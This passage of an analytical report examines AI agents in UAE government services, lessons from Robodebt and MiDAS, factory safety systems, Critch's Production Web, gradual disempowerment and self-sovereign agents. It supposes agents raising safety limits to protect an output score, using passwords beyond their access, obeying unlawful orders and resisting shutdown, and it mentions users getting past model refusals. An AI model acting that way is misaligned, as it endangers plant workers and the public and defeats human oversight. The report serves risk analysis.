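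The government also promises to introduce agents in phases and to assess their performance and impact continuously. This would counteract the pressure if a poor assessment could stop an expansion. The FAA also planned to evaluate its routing tool, but expanded it nationwide before the evaluation was due to end.

### Progress so far

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Two-year target | Announced |
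| May 2026 | Agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support | Launched |
| September 2026 | AI adviser to the Cabinet | Launched |
| October 2026 | "Control tower" for following agents' decisions | Presented by the AI minister |
| November 2026 | Strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for government agents | Approved |
| March 2027 | Mira, an agent through which people will use government services | Planned |

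The four agents launched in May have modest roles, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026). The procurement agent supports staff who buy goods and services, the tax agent helps verify data and review tax records, the customer service agent finds information for staff, and the technical agent helps run IT systems. Most of this would be level 1 on EASA's scale for aviation, meaning a person still decides. The launch announcement gave no figures for how many cases the agents handle or how often they are wrong.

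Adnoc, the state oil company, told the same meeting that it had more than 115 agents in departments such as finance, procurement and auditing. That is evidence of wide use at a state-owned company, but it doesn't show how agents perform in a ministry that decides people's legal rights.

Preparation has taken up much of the first year. Eight days before the launch, the project team was still working out what the 50% shift would require, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). In August an official described a workshop for more than 100 federal staff as the operational start of deployment (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026)). The Cabinet's AI adviser is meant to make decisions faster and more accurate, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new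 government season begins*. Sky News Arabia's Arabic-language report *How does the UAE monitor artificial intelligence?* mentions the control tower.

In late November the government named 17 companies and institutions that will supply FedAI, as Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. It also recruited nine technology companies to help with training, according to Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*.

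FedAI will give ministries one secure point of access to AI and let them share agents. That should cut costs and make security easier to manage, but it also means more ministries will rely on the same systems. If the shared gateway fails, many services could stop at once, and a flaw in a shared agent would affect every ministry that uses it. Using several suppliers helps only if ministries run different models.

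### Human decisions and appeals

The UAE Cabinet has issued a decree-law on AI in federal bodies, as Al Amir reported on 8 December 2026 in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. The law firm HSF Kramer had previously found that the UAE had guidelines on AI but no AI-specific legislation. The decree-law allows federal bodies to use AI in making decisions, though they remain legally responsible. AI systems may analyse cases and recommend what to do, but they may not exercise discretionary powers.

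If the rules say that anyone with a certain qualification and a clean record must receive a licence, an agent could probably check those conditions, because doing so involves little discretion. An official would have to decide whether to waive a fine for someone who has been ill, since that requires discretion.

The law also requires human oversight that matches the risk and the system's autonomy. Officials must tell people when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them. People keep their existing rights to complain, object and ask for a review.

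These limits are meaningful and rule out much of what the April announcement seemed to promise. Their effect will depend on how the Cabinet's regulations define discretion and oversight. It will also depend on how long reviews take, because a right to a review is much less useful if the review takes two years.

### The case for the plan

Slow decisions can do harm, for example when a family needs housing support or a company can't open without a licence. If a government handles a million applications a year and cuts the average wait from 20 days to 10, people spend ten million fewer days waiting. The UAE government also expects lower costs and higher productivity, and staff freed from routine checks could spend more time on difficult cases. Mira is meant to let people ask for services in their own language and words, which could help anyone who struggles with official forms.

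Agents could also make decisions more consistent. Two clerks may treat identical applications differently because one is tired, biased or badly trained. An agent can apply the same instructions to everyone, and it has no relatives seeking government contracts. But a language model's outputs can vary between runs, as the ordering agents' did in the beer game, so a ministry would need to test for consistency. Manish Ranjan of the research company IDC told Computer Weekly that bias is a particular concern in a population with as many languages and cultures as the UAE's. Ranjan recommends auditing models continuously and deciding in advance which decisions AI may make alone.

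The UAE has published too few results to show whether these benefits outweigh the errors. Two older systems, in Australia and Michigan, have known outcomes, though neither was an AI agent.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began in July 2015 and became largely automated the following year. It worked like this:

1. A computer compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that a person had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks.
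2. If the figures didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain, often by finding payslips that were several years old.
3. If the person didn't reply or had no payslips, the system divided the income evenly across the period.
4. It recalculated the person's benefits from this average and demanded the difference.

Averaging works only if someone earns about the same amount all year, and many people on benefits don't. In an invented example, a worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly claims A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. Averaging the income over the year makes the worker appear to earn A$1,000 every fortnight and to be entitled to only A$50. The system therefore bills the worker for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, when nothing is owed.

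Before the scheme, staff often contacted employers to check what a person had earned, and they started about 20,000 reviews a year. At its peak, the automated system started about 20,000 a week.

The royal commission into Robodebt reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither challenged these rulings nor changed the scheme. It kept sending debt notices until November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case it was going to lose. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

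### MiDAS

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to handle unemployment benefits and detect fraud. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks in which the person hadn't worked.

When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, or gave certain answers, the system could record fraud without an employee looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take both from wages and tax refunds.

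Michigan stopped these fully automatic decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed them. Robert Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had some part. Human involvement may have helped, though the two groups of cases may also have differed. An error rate of 44% is still terrible, and automation bias may explain part of it.

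| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Average a person's income and demand repayment if benefits then look too high | Treat mismatched records as fraud if the person doesn't reply or gives certain answers |
| People affected | About 433,000 | Roughly 44,000 wrong findings in 62,784 reviewed cases |
| Error rate | All debts based only on averaging were unlawful; nobody knows how many amounts were wrong | 85% for the computer alone, 44% with some human involvement |
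| Time until stopped | Over four years | About 22 months |
| Cost | A$971 million against A$406 million in savings, plus later compensation | About $47 million for the system, $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |

The Australian cost figures come from the royal commission. The scheme was meant to save money but lost a great deal, including another A$475 million in compensation that the government agreed to pay in 2025.

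### Which lessons apply to AI agents

An AI agent might have avoided the averaging mistake. It could read a letter about a lost job, detect that someone's wages stopped in June, or ask the employer for dates. Robodebt and MiDAS couldn't do any of this, so their error rates are a poor guide to a modern agent's.

But a better model wouldn't have removed the pressure to keep Robodebt running. Its software did what officials wanted, and they had promised large savings. They continued the scheme despite warnings from lawyers and a tribunal, so they might have ignored a warning from an AI agent too. Assessing officials on their adoption of AI agents could create similar pressure in the UAE, although officials there have promised speed and quality rather than debt recovery.

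Both systems also made people prove they had done nothing wrong, and treated a failure to reply as evidence against them. An agent that gives someone ten days to answer a message would cause the same injustice if nobody checked that the message had arrived.

The UAE's ban on AI discretion might not have stopped Robodebt, because dividing a year's income by 26 involves no discretion. The important choice was to use that formula, and people made it once for hundreds of thousands of cases.

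An agent's mistakes could be harder to correct than Robodebt's. Because Robodebt used a fixed formula, the government could search its records for all the debts that relied on averaging and refund them together. An agent might misjudge 10,000 people for many different reasons and write a plausible explanation for each decision, so investigators might have to reopen every case. A ministry can reduce this problem by recording the evidence, instructions and model version behind each decision.

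Poor data would harm people under either kind of system. The UAE plans to collect information once and share it across government, so people don't have to fill in the same form repeatedly. But if one office records the wrong end date for a job, agents in several others could rely on it. An appeal against one decision would then leave the mistake in the record for the next.

### A million decisions at 99% accuracy

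If an agent makes a million decisions and 99% are correct, 10,000 are wrong. If everyone affected appeals and the appeals office hears 500 cases a month, it needs 20 months to correct them all.

In practice, some people won't appeal a wrong decision, and others will appeal a correct one. The table assumes that the appeals office always decides correctly.

| Who appeals | Appeals | Time needed | Wrong decisions that remain |
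|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a wrong decision | 10,000 | 20 months | 0 |
| One in ten people with a wrong decision | 1,000 | 2 months | 9,000 |
| Everyone with a wrong decision and 1% of the others | 19,900 | About 40 months | 0 |

A ministry could easily mistake the second case for success, because the queue is short and few people complain. Fear or missing paperwork leads many people to pay small debts they don't owe. To learn the real error rate, the ministry would have to check a random sample of decisions, including unchallenged ones.

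If the agent makes a million decisions every year, about 833 wrong ones reach the appeals office each month. The office can hear only 500 appeals a month, so the backlog grows by 333 a month. Either the office needs more staff or the agent's accuracy must rise to 99.4%. A second agent could hear appeals faster, but it shouldn't use the same model as the first.

Accuracy of 99% could still be a large improvement. If human clerks were right 95% of the time, they would make 50,000 mistakes in a million decisions, five times as many as the agent. But the clerks' mistakes would probably be spread across many kinds of people. The agent's 10,000 mistakes could all involve people with irregular incomes, so it could fail everyone in that group and still be 99% accurate overall. Errors with a shared cause can be easier to fix, however, because the ministry could correct the fault and redo all 10,000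 decisions together.

When officials look for something rare, even a very accurate system can make many false accusations. Suppose 1% of a million taxpayers commit fraud, and an agent classifies both honest and dishonest taxpayers correctly 99% of the time. It catches 9,900 of the 10,000 fraudsters but also accuses 9,900 of the 990,000 honest taxpayers, so half of its accusations are false. This is acceptable if an accusation only leads an auditor to take a closer look, but it would be disastrous if the agent could impose penalties.

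### Why mistakes by the state are different

People can't switch tax authorities the way they can switch airlines after getting a bad ticket, and someone whose residence permit is wrongly cancelled can't buy one from a competitor. A private company loses some customers when it treats them badly, but a government agency may not notice a problem until complaints reach a court or a newspaper. The state can also take money from people's wages while they are still trying to prove it made a mistake.

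Responsibility for a wrong decision becomes hard to assign. A minister sets the target, a department writes the rules, a company supplies the model, another ministry provides the data, and an official approves the result, so each can blame someone else. People accused by MiDAS spent years in court arguing over whether they could sue the state, its officials or its contractors. Under the UAE's decree-law, the government body remains responsible, but it may not know what went wrong and so may be unable to tell the person affected.

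Staff who could take over from an agent may also leave. Michigan's unemployment agency cut about a third of its workforce around the time it introduced MiDAS, so fewer people remained to answer questions or check the computer's work. The UAE says it will train its employees instead. This would help preserve a fallback if they also keep practising how to decide cases without the agent, since a course on AI tools doesn't teach someone to assess a disputed tax return from paper records.

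If agents stopped working across several ministries, staff might be unable to pay benefits, clear imports or issue permits for weeks. That would be a systemic failure, and it could be deadly if it also stopped medicines at the border. But most government decisions can wait a few days, unlike the control of aircraft or a power grid, so ministries usually have some time to arrange for staff to do the work manually.

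### Obedient agents and unlawful orders

An agent that works perfectly can still be dangerous if the person directing it wants something unlawful. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone trying to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need.

In September 1972, for example, President Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 200 political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and later gave it to Congress. An obedient tax-auditing agent might have opened all 200 investigations within a minute and given a respectable reason for each.

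A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If an order needs n officials and each would refuse with probability q, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one refuses = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 50 officials and a 5% chance that each refuses, the chance of at least one refusal is about 92%. If agents do most of the work and only two officials are needed, the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented too. Real officials influence and frighten one another, so their choices aren't independent. A ruler can also replace someone who refuses, but a single refusal still takes time to deal with and may alert a judge or a journalist.

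*Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that a dictatorship can keep its AI under full human command and use it to identify dissent, censor speech and restrict travel. In this case, "the machine obeys too well". Nguyen therefore asks both whether people can direct and stop an agent and whether the public can challenge and remove those people. Keeping a human in charge addresses only the first question.

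Officials are an unreliable safeguard, as Robodebt showed. In 2017 compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned the head of the department that the scheme was treating people unfairly, but many other employees carried it out, and it continued for two more years. Officials can also take bribes or refuse lawful orders they dislike, and replacing them with agents could make a government more honest.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train agents to refuse unlawful orders. This would help, but it is difficult to rely on because lawyers often disagree about what is lawful, and a ruler may be able to change the law or the agent's training. In the ANCHOR tests, a persistent user could also get past every model's refusals. An agent can keep a complete record of its orders, which could be better evidence than an official's memory, but only if someone outside the ruler's control can read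 it.

Nguyen points out that the logs and switches that keep agents under control could also help whoever holds them to control the population, so no single ministry or company should have them all. The UAE's AI authority reports to the Cabinet, and seven hereditary rulers choose the country's president, so voters can't remove the people at the top. Nguyen doesn't discuss the UAE, but the country would struggle to pass the second test.

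None of the four agents launched in May does police or military work, and there is no sign that the government intends to use them against opponents. The risk of such use would grow if agents took over investigations, benefits, travel permits and policing while fewer people could object. That would be an extreme form of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because institutions no longer need their work. If this made a tyranny almost impossible to remove, the result could be catastrophic even if no agent malfunctioned.

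A government could reduce this risk by reserving some actions for people, even where an agent would be faster. It might require a named official to approve every investigation of an individual, and give an independent court access to the records. This would slow some legitimate work. The delay would be hard to justify for a parking permit, but worthwhile for a tax investigation of an opposition politician.

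## Manufacturing: from plant control to companies run by AI

A chemical reactor can overheat within minutes, so for decades engineers have kept the equipment that prevents accidents separate from the software that runs production. AI agents now help to write control programs and plan production in some factories. None of the agents described here is sovereign, but some researchers think companies could later hand whole businesses to AI, and that people could then lose control of the economy without any AI system rebelling.

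### The layers of a plant

Suppose a plant makes resin in a heated tank. Sensors measure the temperature and pressure, and a valve lets in steam. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer, reads the sensors many times a second and adjusts the valve to keep the tank at 80 degrees. Planning software decides how much resin to make this week and which customer's order comes first. A separate safety system has its own pressure sensor and its own valve. Its only job is to cut off the steam if the pressure passes a limit.

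| Layer | What it does | How fast it acts | What an agent could do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and machines | Measure and move things | Continuously | Direct a robot |
| Controllers | Hold temperatures, speeds and positions at their targets | Milliseconds to seconds | Write the control program or change its targets |
| Safety system | Stops the process at a dangerous limit | Usually within seconds | Nothing, if the system is properly separate |
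| Planning software | Decides what to make, when and on which machine | Minutes to weeks | Choose and schedule the orders |

A language model often takes seconds to answer, which is too slow to replace a controller that acts every few milliseconds. An agent can still affect the machines by writing the controller's program or by sending the controller new targets while the plant is running. Engineers can test the program before the plant uses it, but nobody can test each new target in advance.

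### Agents in factories in 2026

In October 2026 Siemens, the German engineering company, presented new AI tools at its electronics factory in Erlangen, as part of a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA. The tools include production-planning agents, which Siemens says cut costs by up to 20%. It also reports that preparing production entirely in simulation cuts engineering work by up to 85%. Both figures are the company's own and describe the best results rather than typical ones.

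In November Siemens launched an engineering agent for a control system used in chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. The agent explains and checks existing control programs and builds new parts of them from engineering data. It works with engineers, so it has little autonomy, but a mistake they miss could end up in a program that controls a refinery. In April Siemens (2026) and the robotics company Humanoid announced that they were bringing a humanoid robot into factory operations.

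Cedrik Neike, the Siemens board member in charge of factory automation, estimated that factories are 30% to 40% automated today and that AI could raise this to 70% or 80% (EconoTimes, *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%*, 2026). Siemens sells the equipment, so this is partly a sales forecast. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported from Erlangen that a fully autonomous factory was still a goal. Its headline said that the final decision stays with a person.

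Tests of language models on control tasks give good reason for caution. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs control programs written by language models in a simulated plant, where machines and workpieces respond to each command. The benchmark combines 100 tasks in moving machinery and handling materials with different conditions to make 473 cases. It scores success and safety violations separately. A program might deliver every box and still drive a robot arm through a space where a person could be standing.

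Control programs could pass a preliminary check of their format and their connections to the equipment, then fail the task or violate a safety condition in the simulated plant. CrowdStrike's faulty update had also passed an automatic check. The workflows Kim and colleagues tested for producing the programs did not consistently improve their performance in simulation. Engineers therefore need to test a control program against a simulation of the whole process, although simulations also leave things out.

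*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents with a more direct role. A digital twin is a software model of a plant, kept up to date with live data. In this design, a program turns raw signals from controllers and robots into descriptions of events. Each agent receives the events relevant to its role and responds with a control command in a fixed format.

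The researchers tested whether this loop worked in a modular production system and whether extra training made the commands more accurate. These were feasibility tests, so a plant owner can't use them to estimate how often such agents would do something dangerous in a year. A fixed format keeps out garbled commands, but it doesn't keep out a correctly formatted instruction to open the wrong valve.

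### Safety systems that an agent can't alter

An independent safety system lets a plant use software that sometimes makes mistakes. For the resin tank,

accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that the safety system fails when needed

Suppose a planning agent pushes the pressure past the limit once a year, and the safety system fails one time in 1,000. An accident would then happen about once every 1,000 years. The agent can be fairly unreliable without making the plant very dangerous, because the safety system doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

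This protection gets weaker if the agent relies on it too often. For example, resin might set faster near the pressure limit, so an agent trying to raise output might run the tank there and cross the limit 100 times a year. The safety system would be as reliable as before, but the expected time between accidents would fall to ten years. Operators should therefore treat every emergency shutdown as a warning about the agent, even when nobody is hurt.

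If the agent can also change the safety limit, one wrong belief can defeat both layers. For example, it might wrongly conclude that the pressure sensors are reading too high, let in more steam, and raise the limit to avoid a false alarm. If it does this in one dangerous situation in ten, and there is one such situation a year, an accident happens about every ten years, however reliable the safety equipment is. An agent might also raise the limit because its score depends on output and every shutdown loses a day's production.

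A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shows how this separation can fail. The attackers reached a computer that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers and installed malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers. The controllers had a physical key meant to block such changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed programming. The attack was discovered only because the malware triggered two emergency shutdowns, apparently by mistake.

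No AI was involved, but an agent with access to that computer would have had the same opportunity. Like the PocketOS agent, it might find a password that nobody meant it to use. But an agent can't turn a metal key, so a plant that keeps the key in the right position is protected even if it finds every password. Government agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants.

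An independent safety system covers only the hazards its designers thought of, so it won't stop an agent from making the wrong dose of a medicine at a safe temperature. It also protects people by stopping production. If a hundred plants used the same agent and it pushed them all past their safety limits in one week, every safety system might work perfectly and the country might still run short of the chemicals that clean its drinking water.

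### The Production Web

Safety systems also don't affect what a company makes, whom it trades with or how many people it employs. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how automating those decisions could end in human extinction, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His story of the "Production Web" begins with software that advises managers. The table lists each step and the conditions it requires.

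| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Managers let the software direct their staff | AI can do nearly all of a manager's work, including settling conflicts |
| Companies that automate less fall behind | Competition strongly rewards removing people |
| Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mostly with each other | Robots can build and repair almost everything they need |
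| They replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages | Machines are cheaper and faster at every job that matters |
| Regulators, courts and the companies' own boards lose track of what the companies are doing | Oversight can't keep up with the speed and complexity of business |
| People find they can't shut the companies down | They depend on the goods, and no adequate fallback remains |
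| The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen | Their goals conflict with human survival, and nobody can change them |

Each company's goal is roughly to maximise production. More precisely, its goal is whatever pattern of behaviour its software learned while being tuned for good business results, and nobody can inspect that pattern directly. For years this hardly matters, because the companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices.

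In one of Critch's variations, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to follow or lose importance. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a digital currency cover the Earth with factories little more than a year after their launch.

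Critch's main point is that all the versions end the same way. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off, no matter who walks in front. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going because a company that keeps its human managers loses business to a rival that doesn't. Making one company or one AI system safe may therefore not change the outcome.

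Companies can each make a reasonable choice and all end up worse off. In an invented example, ten manufacturers each spend €2 million a year on staff who could run their plants without AI. Each time one of them cuts these staff, the expected cost of a long breakdown across the industry rises by €3 million a year, which all ten share equally. The company that makes the cut saves €2 million and bears only €300,000 of the extra cost, so it gains €1.7 million. But if all ten make the cut, each saves €2 million and bears €3 million in extra costs, which leaves it €1 million a year worse off.

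A rule requiring all manufacturers to keep enough trained staff could prevent this. The regulator would have to know how many people a plant needs in an emergency, and might depend on the companies for that information. It would also have to act before the staff left. In Critch's story, regulators fail at both. The companies start to pay each other in digital currencies that leave no useful records, and courts see no harm to consumers because prices keep falling.

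This last step is less convincing than the others. Critch bases it on competition law, which in the United States has long focused on harm to consumers. But a company that poisons a river can break environmental law even if its products are cheap. The story works only if governments stop enforcing many kinds of law, or find that they can't.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. If AI does the work, that need disappears and people's ability to steer gets weaker.

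A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because an employer needs her work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If companies no longer needed workers, most households would lose their main income. Unless those households received money in some other way, companies would have less reason to make what they want.

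Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a heavily automated country to a "rentier state", which gets much of its income from oil or another resource and so depends less on its citizens. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without giving everyone else much say. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might also have little to lose by ignoring the public. Automating the police and army would also remove the people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

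The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs less of its citizens' money. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so it can't show what would happen if a government hardly needed people.

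Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes a grimmer comparison with the horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People are in a much stronger position because, unlike horses, they can vote, own land and object. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about whether people would keep that position.

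Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to fix another can simply move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it replaces lost wages, but people now depend on the government for their food, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. If it later stops serving them, they will have lost one of their main ways to resist.

The result could be mild or severe. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions and none seeks power. The severe form would clearly be a catastrophe, and the mild one might be too if the loss of influence were permanent.

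### When dependence becomes irreversible

People can rely on machines without permanently losing control. Most people couldn't feed themselves without tractors, but they can still decide who makes tractors and under what rules. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so neither long dependence nor a temporary loss of control is enough.

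A plant could probably recover from lost skills alone. Suppose an automated chemical plant has four experienced operators left and needs a hundred to run by hand. If each operator can train two more every two years, and the new ones can then train others, the plant has 12 operators after two years, 36 after four and 108 after six. Six years is too long in an emergency, so the owners couldn't just switch the agents off. But they could plan a gradual return to manual control while the agents kept the plant running.

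That return becomes much harder if the last operators retire, or if the plant's suppliers have lost their staff too. Companies may also stop training people for a job before AI can do it, because they expect it to soon. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this speeds up the replacement of human workers. A young person who expects agents to run chemical plants in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to run one.

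Dependence would become irreversible only if the automated companies could also keep running without human help and resist attempts to change them. They would need to mine ore, make chips, generate power and repair their own machines. They would also need either a government that wanted them to continue or automated forces of their own to protect them. As long as they need human engineers to keep their power stations running, people can demand something in return.

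Mohseni's mathematical model makes this idea more precise. It compares what people receive alongside AI with what they had before AI existed. In the model,

- x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before;
- θ is the share of its full productivity that AI could keep without human help;
- γ is the share of AI's output that people could destroy if cooperation broke down.

If the AI doesn't care about people at all, it will leave them enough only if

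x < (1 − θ) + γ

The term 1 − θ is the share of its output that the AI gains from human help. Suppose people need 10% of resources. If the AI would be only 60% as productive without them, their help is worth 40% of its output, so it still benefits after leaving them enough. If it becomes 95% as productive without them, their help is worth only 5%, and it gains by giving them less than they need. If people could also destroy 20% of its output, the right-hand side rises to 25%, and an acceptable deal is possible again. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good deal, because an AI with enough bargaining power could push people's share lower.

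Mohseni assumes that γ shrinks as AI becomes more capable, because a fixed amount of damage then matters less. In most of its results, the model also treats all AI systems as one party, although real companies would have different owners and goals. An AI that cared about people might leave them enough even if it didn't need them. Mohseni concludes that mutual need can provide more time to make AI systems care about people but can't replace that work.

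### Who could still intervene

The Production Web scenario has seven steps, so it may be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 8%. Critch's different versions of the scenario partly address this by showing that several routes could lead to the same outcome. But they share some assumptions, most importantly that companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient.

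A reviewer who considered Critch's post one of the most important on the subject doubted this, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. Neike estimates that most factory work is still not automated after decades of industrial robots. *AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. Slow adoption would give people time to notice problems, but this would help only if they acted on them.

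Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would keep control through their property. If AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to the human owners of the companies, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. Competition rewards owners for using AI to make money, but gives them no obvious reason to transfer ownership of that money to AI.

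Davidson also points out that a few governments and companies control the most advanced AI. Their leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and are few enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that a future in which researchers solve the technical problem of aligning AI with human intentions but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

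Supporters of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that property is only as secure as the government that protects it. Owners can also lose out when the source of wealth changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who started in a strong position but lost power to industrialists during the Industrial Revolution. And formal authority can outlast real control. Officials collect taxes in the British king's name, but Parliament decides how to spend them. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolt, so the example of the monarchy may fit a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

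Davidson's objection seems strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers much less reassurance to people who own little. A future in which a few thousand shareholders control an automated economy would require fewer unlikely steps than the Production Web, and it would be a disaster for most of humanity if those shareholders chose to ignore everyone else.

**Customers.** Companies that sell to households have to make things people want. In the Production Web, companies can avoid this constraint by trading with each other. For example, a steel company sells to a robot maker, which sells to a mining company, which sells ore to the steel company. Such a loop can keep growing without selling anything to households, but it gives its human owners nothing to eat or live in. The owners might accept this for years while their shares rise in value, but they would have a strong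 reason to object if they could never spend the proceeds.

**Courts and voters.** *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity that AI systems would run. In response to the objection that this would speed up disempowerment, it argues that people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but expect them to matter less if politicians rely on AI to write laws and interpret existing ones. A court can order a company to stop, but whether it would do so depends on how many people would lose their heating that night. A government therefore needs to prepare a replacement service before it needs the order.

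**Energy suppliers.** An automated company needs electricity, but Mohseni's model suggests that power companies would have great influence over it only if it couldn't buy elsewhere. If five identical suppliers compete, each has to accept a low price, and none can demand better treatment for the public. A single supplier, or a group acting together, could demand it, but might use its position to protect only itself. Control over power or chips therefore doesn't automatically give the public influence.

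People who work on one institution often expect another to solve the problem. Economists may count on the government, and political scientists on the economy or the culture. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares this to a shell game. Each expectation is reasonable on its own, but all these institutions would need people less at the same time.

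This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that all the safeguards would fail together, or how. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for leaving their social mechanisms underdeveloped. Davidson similarly asks for concrete cases in which companies would have strong reasons to do something deadly, such as stopping food production, and for estimates of how strong those reasons would be. Until someone provides these, the possibility is serious, but the argument gives little basis for estimating its probability.

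### Trends to watch

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. Mohseni would also track how far AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power. The table adds related signs.

| Trend | Would support the scenario | Would weaken it |
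|---|---|---|
| Skills | Plants stop training operators | Plants regularly run without agents |
| Decisions | Boards approve nearly everything AI proposes because they can't assess it | Boards often reject proposals, and the companies stay competitive |
| Trade | Automated companies sell a growing share of their output to each other | Household demand still determines what they make |
| Physical supply | Robots build and repair power stations and chip factories without people | These still need many human workers |
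| Regulation | Countries relax their rules to attract automated companies | A regulator stops a large automated company and essential services continue |

Neither employment nor workers' share of income reliably shows whether people still control the factories. Workers' share of income could fall because robots make factory owners richer, even if elected governments still control the factories. Employment could stay high while AI makes all the important decisions and people do manual work. The Erlangen factory's savings are also very little evidence of who is in control, because a company can cut costs with AI and keep every means of stopping it.

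A government could learn more from planned interruptions. It might ask one large chemical company to run without its agents for a week each year, starting with a plant whose customers have plenty of stock. If output fell by only 10%, people could still run the company as a usable fallback. If the company said even one day was impossible, the government would know it had to rebuild that fallback while the company's engineers could still help.

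## Agents that earn and spend their own money

The companies in the Production Web start out with human owners, who could at first stop paying for the AI that runs the companies. A self-sovereign agent would pay its own bills, so it could keep running after its creators lost interest. There is no public evidence that any agent is fully self-sovereign yet.

In several recent experiments, agents were given bank accounts, told to make as much money as they could, and allowed to spend without approval for each purchase. Their mandate is closer to a sovereign agent's than a factory agent's or a Waymo car's is. But the experimenters paid for the computing and could stop the agents at any time.

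### Four properties and four levels

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent by four properties:

- operational independence: it carries out tasks and uses online services without a person overseeing it in real time;
- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money and computing power to keep running without a fixed sponsor;
- persistence: no single person or company can easily shut it down;
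- adaptive capability: it changes its strategies and tools when conditions change.

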